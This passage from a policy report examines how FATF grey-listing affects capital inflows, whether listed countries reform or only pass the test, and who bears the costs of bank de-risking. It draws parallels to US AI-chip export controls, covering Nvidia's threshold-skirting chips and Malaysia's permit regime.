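Some of the missing money may have moved to informal channels. Kida and Paetzold checked this using "errors and omissions" in the balance of payments, the record of a country's transactions with the rest of the world. This entry makes the two sides of the record balance, so it includes flows that statisticians can't trace. It rose slightly around the time of listing, but far too little to explain the fall in recorded inflows.

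### The 2026 estimates

Lagarda and Verastegui revisited the question using data up to 2024 for 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had listed. They also had records of interbank payment messages from 2010 to 2017. They measured the effect in more than one way because a comparison over several quarters measures something different from a comparison at a single date.

For the longer comparison, they used double machine learning, which removes what an algorithm could have predicted. One model predicts a country's inflows from its economy and world conditions, without using the listing as an input. Another predicts how likely the country is to be near a listing date. The authors subtract both predictions from what actually happened and check whether the leftovers are correlated. For example, suppose the models predict inflows of 5% of GDP and a 10% chance of listing, but FATF lists the country and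 inflows are only 3%. The leftovers are −2 percentage points for inflows and +0.9 for listing. If unexpected listings regularly coincide with unexpectedly low inflows, the method attributes the shortfall to the listing.

To keep the algorithm from memorising the data, the paper splits the countries into five groups and predicts each group's figures with models trained on the other four. But the models can adjust only for factors in the data, so if an unrecorded corruption scandal both frightened investors and led to a listing, the estimate would attribute the scandal's effect to the listing.

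By this method, bank inflows fell by about 1.8% of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by 2.3%. The paper gives a range of 1.3–2.6% based on this method, its version of double-selection lasso and its other checks.

For the shorter comparison, they used a regression discontinuity in time, which looks for a sudden break at the date of publication. They fitted one straight line to a country's inflows in the quarters before the listing and another to the quarters after it, using at most a year of data on each side and giving the most weight to the nearest quarters. The gap between the lines at the listing date is the estimated effect. A country's courts and banking supervisors don't change much from one quarter to the next, so they are a less likely cause of a sudden gap. Inflows fell by an estimated 1.2–1.4 percentage points of quarterly GDP. The drop disappeared when the researchers repeated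 the test as if the listings had happened at other FATF meetings.

For a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion, the range from the longer comparison works out as:

0.013 × $25 billion = $325 million
0.026 × $25 billion = $650 million

So it would receive between $325 million and $650 million less per quarter around the time of its listing. The sudden drop at publication would be $300 million to $350 million. The first range covers a longer period that includes this drop, so adding the two would count the drop twice.

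Lagarda and Verastegui also convert their results into annual terms, which gives a much smaller fall in capital inflows, 0.5–0.6% of annual GDP by either machine-learning method. They multiply the quarterly estimate by the share of GDP that ever-listed countries produced while they were on the list, so the result averages over time on and off the list. The quarterly figure is more useful to a government that wants to know what a listing costs while it lasts. If the effect held for a full year, the example country, with an annual GDP of $100 billion, would lose $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion in capital inflows.

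Capital inflows fell more in emerging and developing economies (2.5% of quarterly GDP) than in advanced ones (1.2%, not statistically significant). The fall was also somewhat larger in countries that trade a lot or have few restrictions on capital. Recorded capital outflows rose in the 2026 study, possibly because foreign lenders declined to renew loans and borrowers had to repay them. Kida and Paetzold, by contrast, had found that outflows fell at the time of listing, after surging in the preceding quarters.

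### Coming off the list

A country regains only part of the lost inflows when it leaves the list. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that inflows rise at delisting by 40–70% of the amount they fell at listing. If the example country lost $350 million a quarter when it joined the list, it would regain $140 million to $245 million a quarter when it left.

The authors attribute the shortfall after delisting to the fact that a banking relationship takes longer to build than to end. To reopen its Nepalese account, the New York bank would have to examine the customer from scratch, agree terms and get approval from its compliance department. Another bank might open an account sooner, but it would have to take the same steps. The comparison covers only about a year after delisting, so the shortfall may not be permanent.

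This is one of the weaker estimates in the paper. For bank inflows, some tables give the standard error of the recovery as 0.45 and others as 0.65, against an estimated rise of 0.76 points. With the larger error, the rise is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper also lists 12,846 observations of capital inflows, but 86 countries over 25 years could supply at most 8,600. When the authors leave out countries that FATF listed more than once, only 13 listings remain for the test of bank inflows at the listing date. The results point in the same direction across methods, but the recovery figure in particular needs to be confirmed with someone else's data.

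### Why the IMF and 2026 figures differ

Both studies divide quarterly flows by quarterly GDP, so the difference between the 7.6% and the 2.3% doesn't come from the denominator. If one study had used annual GDP instead, the same fall would look a quarter as large.

| | Kida and Paetzold | Lagarda and Verastegui |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Quarterly GDP | Quarterly GDP |
| Period | 2000–2017 | 2000–2024 |
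| Countries (of which listed) | 81 (28) | 86 (45) |
| Allowance for worldwide shocks | Year by year | Quarter by quarter |
| Fall in capital inflows | 7.6% | 2.3% |
| Loss per quarter with GDP of $25 billion | $1.9 billion | about $570 million |

Statistical method does not explain much of the gap either, because Lagarda and Verastegui also tried double-selection lasso and got at most 2.6%. The time window explains a little more, since Kida and Paetzold's estimate fell to 4.8% when they looked only one quarter either side of the listing, but that is still about twice the later figure. The gap does not come from rich countries diluting the average, because the 2026 estimate for emerging and developing economies alone is 2.5%.

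The timing of the listings may matter more. FATF listed over 20 countries in February 2010, when the world economy was still recovering from the financial crisis. If money was moving unusually that quarter, some of the movement could look like an effect of listing in a study that adjusts for worldwide shocks year by year. Adjusting quarter by quarter removes anything that hit all countries at once. The later study also has 17 more listed countries, so a few dramatic cases have less influence on the average. Finding out how much each difference contributes would require rerunning one study on the other's data, but 2–3% of quarterly GDP looks like a better guide to the effect of a typical listing than 7.6%.

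### Doubts about the whole effect

Several studies found no clear effect. Robert Kudrle's 2009 study of 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007 found little systematic change in their share of offshore banking. A 2017 study by Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro covered 126 countries between 2000 and 2015. It found no consistent effect on foreign bank claims overall, and none on inflows, but bank outflows grew by about 23% a year more while a country was on the list.

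These results are weaker evidence against an effect of listing than they may seem. Kudrle studied an older version of the list and countries that specialised in attracting money from people who wanted few questions asked. Balakina and her colleagues used annual data, which can easily hide a drop lasting two quarters.

A more direct challenge came in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (2021), in which Case-Ruchala and Nance questioned whether markets were the source of FATF's influence. They published a fuller version in 2024. They began by reproducing Morse's result, a fall of 0.157 on a logarithmic scale. The summaries give this as 16%, but it converts to 14.5%. Her model had left out countries that lacked figures for inflation, debt or any of the other control variables, so only ten of 47 listed countries remained.

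The controls made little difference to the result for those ten countries, so Case-Ruchala and Nance dropped the controls and brought the other countries back in. The estimated fall shrank to less than 3%, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. They then tried a newer method that compares each group of countries listed at the same time with countries that were never listed. They found no significant effect on bank lending, share and bond purchases, direct investment or World Bank aid.

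That is strong evidence against the claim that every listing cuts a country's foreign bank lending by a sixth, but weaker evidence that listing has no effect. For quarterly bank lending, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, and Morse's original estimate is well within that range.

They also held seven interviews with people who work on customer checks, which suggested that the list has little influence on banks. Banks consult dozens of other lists and buy detailed profiles of individual customers from specialist companies. A group of 13 global banks has a standard questionnaire for assessing other banks, and none of its 107 questions is about FATF's lists. This is hard to reconcile with software that reacts as soon as FATF publishes. But a bank can have excellent information about a large customer and still decide that a small one in a listed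 country isn't worth investigating. The interviews may describe how banks treat large customers, while Morse's theory describes how they treat small ones.

Case-Ruchala and Nance think governments comply mainly because they believe the list will hurt them. If so, the rapid spread of laws after 2010 doesn't show that money was leaving. A finance minister who expects a listing to be ruinous will push a law through parliament beforehand, even if foreign banks would not have reacted.

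The argument is hard to resolve because two problems distort the results in opposite directions. FATF chooses countries with weak controls, and many of them also have corruption, unstable politics or failing banks that would drive investors away anyway. A simple comparison with other countries therefore tends to exaggerate the effect of listing. But evaluations take a long time and FATF publishes the reports, so a bank can start withdrawing a year before the listing. Comparing the quarters just before and just after the listing misses these early withdrawals and makes the effect look too small. Lagarda and Verastegui found some sign of this, with capital inflows dropping 1.6 points when measured from the first public announcement and 1.4 points when measured from the formal listing.

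A listing probably reduces inflows to emerging economies for at least a few quarters. The drop is large enough to matter to a finance ministry but much smaller than in a financial crisis. The evidence is much too noisy to predict the effect on any one country.

### What to expect from a chip list

A chip list has more force from the start because exporters must by law get a licence for most sales of advanced chips to the five countries that BIS named in November 2026. Even if every bank and supplier ignored the list, a Brazilian company would have to wait for a decision and might not get the one it wanted. Market enforcement would add to this. The FATF research can suggest who might react but not by how much, because the rule has been in force for only a few weeks and a percentage of GDP can't be converted into a number of chips.

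Chip sellers are in a similar position to the New York bank. Suppose a server maker has more orders than it can fill. A buyer in Kuala Lumpur needs a licence and close checks on its ownership, while a buyer in Frankfurt needs much less paperwork. The seller can serve the Frankfurt buyer first and lose nothing. As long as chips are scarce, small buyers in the named countries could be served last even when BIS would have approved their licences.

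Lenders, by contrast, worry about delay. A data centre repays its loans by renting out its chips, so if a licence is late, it owes interest but has no chips to rent out. On a $500 million loan at 8%, a six-month delay costs $20 million in interest. A bank might charge more for that risk or refuse to release the money until the licence arrives. Insurers could raise premiums or decline to cover losses from breaches of export rules.

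If these reactions occur, they may well outlast the listing. A company that has put its data centre in another country because of the rule won't move it when BIS changes the rule. But the doubts about FATF's list apply here too. A seller negotiating an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars can afford to investigate the buyer thoroughly, and then has less reason to rely on the country's reputation. Sellers would be more cautious mostly with small and unfamiliar buyers.

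American companies are exempt from the licence requirement, which makes it possible to test for the effect of private caution. If they start to face longer waits or more expensive loans in Malaysia than in a country BIS did not name, such as the Philippines, the requirement can't be the direct cause, and private caution is the most likely explanation. The comparison would be imperfect because exporters must report sales under the exemption, and American companies may gain customers from local rivals still waiting for licences.

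## Do listed countries fix the problem or learn to pass the test?

Listed countries usually change their laws, but they improve enforcement less reliably. FATF's assessors grade laws and results separately, so their ratings show the difference. A country can get full marks for a law that makes companies register their beneficial owners, and poor marks for results if nobody checks what the companies write down. A government trying to get off an American chip list faces the same temptation to change the law without enforcing it, since it can publish a new permit rule in weeks but may need years to build a customs service that catches smugglers.

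### The gap between laws and results

FATF (2022) compared the grades for laws and for results in the 120 countries that it and its regional bodies had evaluated since 2013. The pass grades are "compliant" and "largely compliant" for laws, and "high" and "substantial" for results. A "moderate" grade for results, which means that a country still needs major improvements, is not a pass. On average, countries passed about 30 of the 40 Recommendations on laws (76%), but only between two and three of the 11 outcomes used to grade results (21%).

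FATF's members passed 85% of the grades for laws and 43% of those for results. Countries that belonged only to regional bodies, which make up most of the grey list, passed 73% and 14%, so they trailed FATF's members much further on results than on laws. The gap between laws and results was especially wide on company ownership, where 52% of all the countries had adequate laws but 9% were getting good results from them.

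FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach, and the dates of their risk assessments support the complaint. A government is supposed to study how criminals launder money in its country and then direct its police and supervisors accordingly. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had finished their latest study less than a year before the assessors arrived, and about a fifth less than six months before. That left these countries little time to act on what they found.

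The figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, however. FATF updated the grades for laws when countries passed new ones after their evaluations, but it did not update the grades for results, so countries got no credit for improving enforcement later.

FATF began a new round of evaluations in 2024 that puts more emphasis on results. FATF (2026) gives the grades of the first seven countries, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Ministry rules out gray-list risk after FATF review* adds Turkey's, from September 2026.

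| Country | Passes for laws (of 40) | Passes for results (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 |
| Latvia | 39 | 10 |
| Austria | 39 | 3 |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 |
| Turkey | 38 | 3 |
| Italy | 36 | 8 |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 |

Together these countries passed 93% of the grades for laws and 52% of those for results. That doesn't show that the world has improved since 2022, because the group is small and mostly prosperous and FATF has revised the outcomes it grades. Comparing countries within the table is more useful. Austria and Latvia have equally good laws on FATF's measure, but Latvia passed ten outcomes and Austria passed three. Once a country has most of the required laws, you can't tell much about how well its system works by counting them.

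Belgium did worst on both measures. FATF's president said the country needed to do more "to put policies into practice", according to *FATF gives Belgium mixed review* (2025), a notice from ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists. Belgium was rated "moderate" in nine outcomes but "low" in none, so its grades did not put it into review for the grey list.

### The case that listing produces superficial compliance

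Nkechikwu Valerie Azinge-Egbiri and co-authors argued in 2025 that listing traps developing countries in superficial compliance. Lancaster University's *Strengthening Nigeria's anti-money laundering framework* makes the same criticism. It finds that grey-listing reduces developing countries' foreign investment and trade, and that it hits them disproportionately because the process is inconsistent and opaque.

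Listed countries can fall into a trap that starts with a shortage of skilled people. A government with a few dozen trained financial investigators must answer FATF's questions up to three times a year while banks and investors pull back. Its quickest way to show progress is to copy FATF's wording into national law. The country then leaves the list, the pressure stops, and the courts work much as before. The next evaluation finds poor results, and FATF may list the country again.

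The grey list offers some support for this account. At least 11 of the 18 countries on it after October 2026 had been on FATF's lists before and had come off, among them Angola, Kenya, Nepal and Vietnam. Nigeria left in 2013 and returned in 2023. But FATF did not grade results separately until it adopted a new method in 2013, which means many of these countries faced a harder test the second time. Their return shows that the first round of reforms left them with weak systems, but not that they had deliberately reformed for show.

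The main reply is that today's action plans require results that a country cannot achieve just by passing a law. In *Increased monitoring June 2022* (2022), FATF still wanted the Cayman Islands, which had missed all its deadlines, to show that its prosecutions were leading to dissuasive penalties. FATF also sends experts to check the results before a country can leave the list.

Enforcement can also improve without a listing. Malaysia, which was not on the grey list, had no prosecutions for terrorist financing at the time of its 2015 evaluation. It has convicted seven people since 2019, according to FATF's *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025). The convictions are few, but they suggest that regular evaluations cause some of the improvement that FATF credits to the list.

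### The United Arab Emirates

FATF grey-listed the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in March 2022. Dubai had become a major centre for gold, property and trading companies, and investigators in other countries complained that criminals kept money there. The action plan asked the UAE to:

- send more requests to other countries for evidence;
- get banks, estate agents and gold dealers to file more and better reports of suspicious transactions;
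- study how criminals abused its companies;
- give its financial intelligence unit more resources;
- bring more money-laundering cases, of the kinds that mattered most there;
- find and stop the evasion of sanctions.

The UAE had plenty of money and a government that could give orders quickly. It had already set up a central office to run the reforms and a specialised money-laundering court in Dubai. By the government's figures, fines on firms that broke the rules roughly tripled between 2022 and 2023. FATF took the country off its list on 23 February 2024, less than two years after adding it.

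Critics thought FATF had taken the UAE off its list too soon. In April 2024 the European Parliament voted against removing the country from the EU's list, with members citing the evasion of sanctions on Russia, and it stayed on that list until August 2025. In May 2024 *Dubai Unlocked*, an investigation by a group of news organisations using leaked property records, found that alleged criminals and people under sanctions owned homes in Dubai. Most of the records dated from 2020 and 2022, so they are better evidence of why FATF listed the UAE than of what the reforms achieved.

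The case of Atul and Rajesh Gupta better illustrates what remained. South Africa accuses the two businessmen of looting its state companies. Police in Dubai arrested them in June 2022, three months after the listing. In February 2023 a Dubai court refused to extradite them, saying South Africa's paperwork did not meet the legal requirements. South Africa disputed this. The plan asked the UAE to send more requests abroad, and refusing another country's request did not count against that item. The UAE could therefore make real progress on its plan while other countries still found it hard to get suspects back.

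### South Africa

South Africa had independent courts and a lively press, but years of political interference had badly weakened its prosecution service and tax authority. Its 2021 evaluation gave it failing grades on 20 of the 40 Recommendations, the threshold for review, and on all 11 outcomes. Parliament hurried through two large packages of amendments in December 2022, but FATF still listed the country two months later.

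That sequence is good evidence that FATF requires more than laws. South Africa had fixed many of the gaps in its laws before it was listed, and the plan it received was mostly about using the new powers. The plan had 22 items in eight areas, including supervising lawyers and estate agents, keeping accurate records of company owners, seizing more criminal property, and updating a study of how terrorists raised money.

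By February 2025 South Africa had completed 20 of the 22 items. The other two concerned results. One required more investigations and prosecutions of serious money laundering, and the other required the same for terrorist financing. FATF accepted these in June, sent its team in the summer, and removed the country from the list in October (FATF, 2025). South Africa had spent two years and eight months on the list, slightly less than the average of about three years that the Commonwealth Lawyers Association gives for six African countries.

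Critics replied that the people most responsible for looting state companies were still free. The plan required a sustained increase in complex cases, which prosecutors can achieve without convicting anyone powerful. The Treasury itself said that more work remained after leaving the list. The next evaluation, due to finish in 2027, will show whether the increase lasted.

Listing led police and supervisors in both countries to do more, but critics complained that powerful people remained out of reach. A plan that counts requests, reports and prosecutions can show whether agencies are busier, but it is a poor guide to how much dirty money there is, because nobody can measure that directly.

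Turkey is an early example of what happens after a country leaves the list. It was listed from October 2021 to June 2024. Turkish Minute reports that Turkey received passing grades for its laws in 28 of 40 areas in its earlier evaluation and in 39 by its last follow-up. In the new evaluation in 2026, it received 38 passing grades for laws and three out of 11 for results. The other eight results were graded "moderate". None had fallen back to the lowest grade, and the finance ministry was right that Turkey was in no immediate danger of returning to the list. But Turkey still needed major improvements in those eight areas, even though it had met the conditions for leaving.

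### Politics, charities and the 2024 criteria

FATF's members decide by consensus, which leaves room for bargaining. Pakistan is the best-documented case. The United States and its allies pushed to list Pakistan in 2018, and FATF agreed after China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections. By June 2021 Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 items in its plan, but FATF kept it on the list and gave it a second plan. That summer India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of his party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list.

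A politician talking to his own party has reason to exaggerate. The missing item was also important because it concerned prosecuting the leaders of terrorist groups, and the second plan came from a separate evaluation. The case suggests that rivals can influence how much attention and benefit of the doubt a country gets, though they need real weaknesses to point to.

*The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing*, published by the British security think tank RUSI, also criticises the practice of punishing developing countries that pose little threat to the world's financial system. After the February 2024 meeting, 12 of the 21 countries on the grey list were in sub-Saharan Africa. Poorer states tend to have weaker courts and supervisors, so this doesn't prove bias. But a listing is meant to protect the financial system, and a laundering scheme in London or New York can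 move far more money than one in Bamako.

FATF's rules have also given governments an excuse to restrict charities. Under one Recommendation, countries must stop terrorists from abusing non-profit organisations. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law that let the interior ministry suspend board members of charities under investigation for terrorism. The law's official purpose was to combat weapons financing and address FATF's criticisms, but Turkish prosecutors had often used terrorism charges against the government's critics. In 2023 Amnesty International accused India of targeting human rights groups with laws it had adopted or tightened to meet FATF's standards. Both governments could claim to be following international standards while doing something FATF had not asked for.

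FATF narrowed the Recommendation in 2023, asking countries to focus on charities at real risk and avoid disrupting the rest. In June 2026 it also changed its standard on terrorism sanctions so that the sanctions do not block humanitarian aid. These changes make the excuse less convincing, but they came years after the laws they might have prevented.

In October 2024, FATF responded to the complaint about poor countries by changing its listing priorities to put rich countries and large financial sectors first. By October 2026, only four of the 18 grey-listed countries were in sub-Saharan Africa. The number fell mostly because nine of the 12 African countries on the 2024 list had left it, so it is too early to credit the new criteria. The criteria also change only which countries FATF looks at first. A country under review can still concentrate on whatever the assessors count.

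Some listed countries don't even learn to pass the test. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that FATF put Vietnam on notice in October for slow reform, more than three years after listing it.

### Staying just under the line

Firms can also pass a test without doing what the regulator hoped, and this is easiest when the test is a number. The American chip controls of October 2022 required a licence to export a chip to China if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks the company was offering China the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

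| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | Sold in China as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | – |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Substitute for the A100 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | – |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Substitute for the H100 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Replacement for the H800 |

BIS dropped the connection test a year later, which ended unlicensed sales of both substitutes. It also set lower thresholds for processing power, adjusted for a chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20. A chip with the H20's ratio of power to area needed a licence from a TPP of 2,400 upwards, and the H20 came in 1.3% below that:

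148 trillion operations a second × 16 bits = 2,368

The H20 was much slower than an H100 at calculation, but it had more memory and could read from it faster. TPP doesn't count memory size or speed, though both matter a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if companies redesigned chips around a cut-off, she would control the new ones the next day, but the government did not require licences for the H20 until April 2025.

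Nvidia broke no law by selling substitute chips that stayed within the published threshold, and it had shareholders and Chinese customers to satisfy. But the substitutes were still useful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers put considerable effort into working around the chips' slower connections, so the limit did hinder them somewhat.

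Banks have dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so a drug dealer with $38,000 might make four deposits of $9,500 to try to avoid a report. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime in 1986, even if the money is clean. Banks also add up a customer's cash deposits over a day, and they must report suspicious patterns below $10,000.

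The law on structuring depends on the customer's purpose, whereas the chip thresholds depended only on the hardware. BIS has moved some way towards the banks' approach by adding up the computing power of linked data centres when it applies the 12 million TPP threshold for renting to Chinese companies. But a customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers. Each would provide about 11 million TPP, which is below the threshold, and the customer would have about 33 million in total. Chips split between three companies would be awkward to use for one large training run, but they would work well enough for running a model or for several smaller jobs. None of the providers would know about the other two unless the customer told them or the authorities collected the figures.

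BIS could keep the threshold, count everything a customer and its affiliates rent toward it, and revise the number quickly when products start to appear just below it. This is more practical than replacing the number with a test of whether a sale or rental defeats the purpose of the controls. Such a test would avoid the problem, but companies would find it much harder to know what is legal, and cautious ones would turn away customers who pose no danger.

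### Malaysia's permit

Malaysia's own order on AI chips took effect on 14 July 2025, well over a year before BIS listed the country. It required anyone exporting, transhipping or moving American AI chips through Malaysia to have a permit. Companies that knew of misuse, or had reason to suspect it, had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance, even if the chips were not on Malaysia's list of controlled goods.

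Malaysia's government responded to the listing by cooperating more. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators on 18 November to follow the American rules. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), the ministry was investigating alleged re-exports and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for clearer guidance for companies.

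Malaysia has a lot to lose, because its data-centre industry has attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021. The day after BIS released the rule, shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings fell by as much as 19% during trading, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The fall may not last, but it gives local companies a reason to press their government to do whatever would end the listing.

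BIS may have had good grounds for ignoring the permit. Sixteen months after introducing it, MITI was still asking customs whether imported chips had left the country. Permit records would not show smuggled chips, but a ministry that had been actively enforcing the rule would probably have had part of the answer already. FATF had found a similar weakness in Malaysia's financial controls in December 2025. The country passed all 40 grades for laws but had serious trouble turning money-laundering investigations into prosecutions and convictions. If BIS listed Malaysia because its permit wasn't stopping diversion, it was judging results, which is what FATF's critics want.

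But BIS has not said so. South Africa was also listed just after passing new laws, but FATF gave it 22 things to do and removed it when it had done them. Malaysia has no such plan to follow and no stated way off the list.

This affects other governments too. Suppose that a listing would cost a country $1 billion, and that serious enforcement, with inspectors and prosecutions, would cost $100 million. Enforcement pays for itself if it cuts the chance of a listing by more than ten percentage points:

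$100 million ÷ $1 billion = 10%

A government that has watched Malaysia can't tell whether enforcement would cut its own chance of being restricted by 30 percentage points or by two. It may decide to spend the money on lobbying in Washington instead, or to issue a permit rule that takes little effort but at least looks cooperative. It may still choose enforcement because it fears the import restrictions that BIS has threatened or wants to keep American investors, but it would have to guess what BIS wants.

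BIS could give a much clearer signal by publishing what a listed country must do to get off the list, and by choosing measures that are hard to fake. If it counted permits or prosecutions, countries could improve their results with paperwork or easy cases against small traders. Random inspection works better for chips than for money, because a chip is a physical object with a serial number. If 5% of the chips in a country's data centres had gone missing, inspectors who picked 100 at random from the sales records would have less than a 1% chance of finding them all in place. A new law or policy would not be enough to pass such an inspection, but inspectors would have to arrive at short notice and check the serial numbers so that nobody could borrow chips for the day.

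## Who pays when firms avoid whole countries?

When a bank drops a whole class of customers to protect itself, most of the harm falls on honest customers and the people who depend on them. The bank gives up a modest fee, while a family in Mogadishu may lose the cheapest way to get money from a relative in London. Since November 2026, some chip sellers and lenders have started to act similarly. So far they have mostly avoided companies that serve Chinese customers, and the evidence that they are avoiding the five countries BIS named is much weaker.

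### Why a bank drops an honest customer

De-risking makes sense for a bank when a customer brings in less than it costs to check, plus the fine the bank can expect. The bank keeps the customer only if:

R > C + p × F

R is what the bank earns from the customer in a year after ordinary running costs, and C is the yearly cost of checks. F is the size of a possible fine, and p is the chance that this customer leads to one in a given year.

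Suppose a small money-transfer firm earns the bank $60,000 a year and costs $45,000 to check. There is a 1 in 5,000 chance that it will lead to a $100 million fine, so the expected fine is $20,000:

$45,000 + $20,000 = $65,000

The bank is $5,000 better off without it. A large trading company might earn the bank $900,000, cost $150,000 to check and be ten times as likely to cause the same fine. Its total cost is $350,000, so the bank keeps it, even though it is riskier than the customer the bank dropped.

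The bank's calculation also leaves out everyone else's losses. If the small firm's customers send home $30 million a year and have to pay three percentage points more to use another firm, they lose $900,000 while the bank saves $5,000.

In practice, a bank doesn't know p for a new customer until it has paid for the checks, but it can see for free whether the customer's country is on a list. It may therefore rely on the list instead and refuse applicants from listed countries without checking them, especially small applicants.

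### Fewer correspondent banks

The best-documented result is a long decline in correspondent banking. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 governments, counted about 15% fewer relationships at the end of 2017 than in 2011. Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar of the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondents fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018. Both figures come from SWIFT payment messages, so they aren't independent evidence of the decline.

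The value of payments kept growing over the same period. A bank that loses its account in New York can often send payments through another bank that still has one, but it then pays an extra fee and depends on a relationship it doesn't control. The number of country pairs with a direct link fell by only about 10%, so many of the lost relationships were duplicates. The danger is greatest for places that had few relationships to begin with, such as small Pacific islands.

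In a 2015 World Bank survey, about half of the national banking authorities and three-quarters of the large international banks reported a decline in correspondent relationships. In a separate survey of 82 money-transfer firms, 28% said they could no longer get a bank account, and the figure for their agents was 45%. Firms that had lost accounts had more reason to answer, so these percentages may be too high for the industry as a whole.

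### The Somali accounts

In May 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer firms in Britain that it would close their accounts, and said it was worried that some of them had weak controls. Five months earlier HSBC had agreed to pay $1.9 billion over money-laundering and sanctions failures. Several of the firms Barclays was dropping served Somalia, which had almost no working banks. Somalis abroad sent home an estimated $1.3 billion a year, more than the country received in aid.

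Dahabshiil, the largest of the Somali firms, won a temporary injunction in the High Court that November. It settled with Barclays in April 2014 and got more time to find another bank. The British government promised a "safer corridor" for payments to Somalia, but this did little for firms that needed an account straight away.

Money still reached Somalia, partly by routes that are harder for the police to follow. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office interviewed 12 money-transfer firms that served Haiti, Liberia, Nepal or Somalia. All 12 had lost bank accounts in the previous ten years, and some had started moving cash by courier. A bank that closes such an account reduces its risk of a fine, but the authorities lose a record of who paid whom.

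### Exports and aid

Exporters suffer too, because foreign buyers need a way to pay them. Lea Borchert, Ralph De Haas, Karolin Kirschenmann and Alison Schultz studied companies in emerging Europe whose banks had lost correspondent relationships after stricter enforcement of financial-crime rules. The companies exported less, and some stopped exporting. They made up only part of the loss by selling more at home, so their total revenue fell and they employed fewer people. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between countries, because the companies were customers of the affected banks but had not caused the correspondent relationships to end.

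It is less clear whether a listing also reduces aid and development lending. *Economic Consequences of FATF Greylisting* (Morris, Howell and de Koker, 2021) looked for links between listing and a range of economic measures across 173 countries from 2000 to 2019. It found that several measures worsened around a listing, mainly between 2008 and 2015. From 2016 some improved, including stock market value and the share of bank loans in default. The paper suggests that investors had come to expect countries to get off the list, and that FATF had begun to describe listed countries more positively.

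Morris and colleagues warn that a correlation does not prove that listing caused the change. Case-Ruchala and Nance found that listing had no significant effect on World Bank aid. Development lenders have different incentives from commercial banks because their purpose is to work in countries with weak institutions, and a listing may even give them a project to fund.

### Money-laundering rules or low profits?

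Banks were cutting costs anyway after the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators made them hold more capital, low interest rates reduced what they earned on deposits, and many left foreign markets for reasons unrelated to crime. FATF has long argued that money-laundering rules were only one cause of de-risking. The US Treasury agreed in its 2023 de-risking strategy and named profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions.

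But compliance costs are part of profitability. Suppose that when interest rates were higher, the money-transfer firm's account earned the bank $80,000 a year and cost it $65,000 in checks and the expected fine, so the bank kept it. When rates fell, the account earned only $60,000 and the bank closed it. The account would still have been profitable if rates had stayed high or if the bank hadn't faced the $65,000, so the bank could truthfully give either low rates or compliance costs as its reason.

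Rice, von Peter and Boar found that banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit finance, which suggests that fear of illicit money was part of the reason. Low interest rates alone wouldn't explain this pattern. Banks surveyed by the Financial Stability Board gave several reasons, including mergers, low profits, and concerns about money laundering and sanctions. No study has reliably measured how much each reason contributed.

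### What governments tried

For years the main remedy was to tell banks that nobody had asked them to avoid whole countries. FATF said in 2014 that banks should judge customers case by case, and American regulators made similar statements, but the number of correspondent banking relationships kept falling. Such statements don't change a bank's incentives unless it believes inspectors will be more lenient when a customer turns out to be a criminal.

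The Treasury's 2023 strategy identified the customers most likely to lose out: small and medium-sized money-transfer firms, charities working in dangerous places, and foreign banks that make few payments. It recommended clearer and more consistent supervision, and rules that let banks concentrate on serious risks. It did not require banks to take customers back, and it did not pay for the checks or protect banks that made honest mistakes. There is little sign that it brought correspondent banks back.

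In February 2025 FATF changed its standard. Countries must now allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low, and measures should be "proportionate" to the risk. This could lower C for small customers if national supervisors accept lighter checks in practice. Britain also recently narrowed its rule on enhanced checks, which is the right kind of change. It is too early to tell whether banks will reopen accounts.

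Governments have had more success when they dealt with a particular bank. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, was about to lose its only bank, Australia's Bendigo Bank, which had decided to leave. Under a treaty signed in December 2024, Australia helped bring in Commonwealth Bank to replace it. That solved the problem for Nauru, but few countries have a rich neighbour with a strategic reason to find them a bank.

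### Chip sellers go further than the rule

The closest parallel in computing power comes from the companies that sell Nvidia's chips to neoclouds, firms that rent out AI chips. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers had told neoclouds they would not supply chips if any of the computing power went to Chinese companies. The report relies on two unnamed sources, and it isn't clear how many sellers have set this condition.

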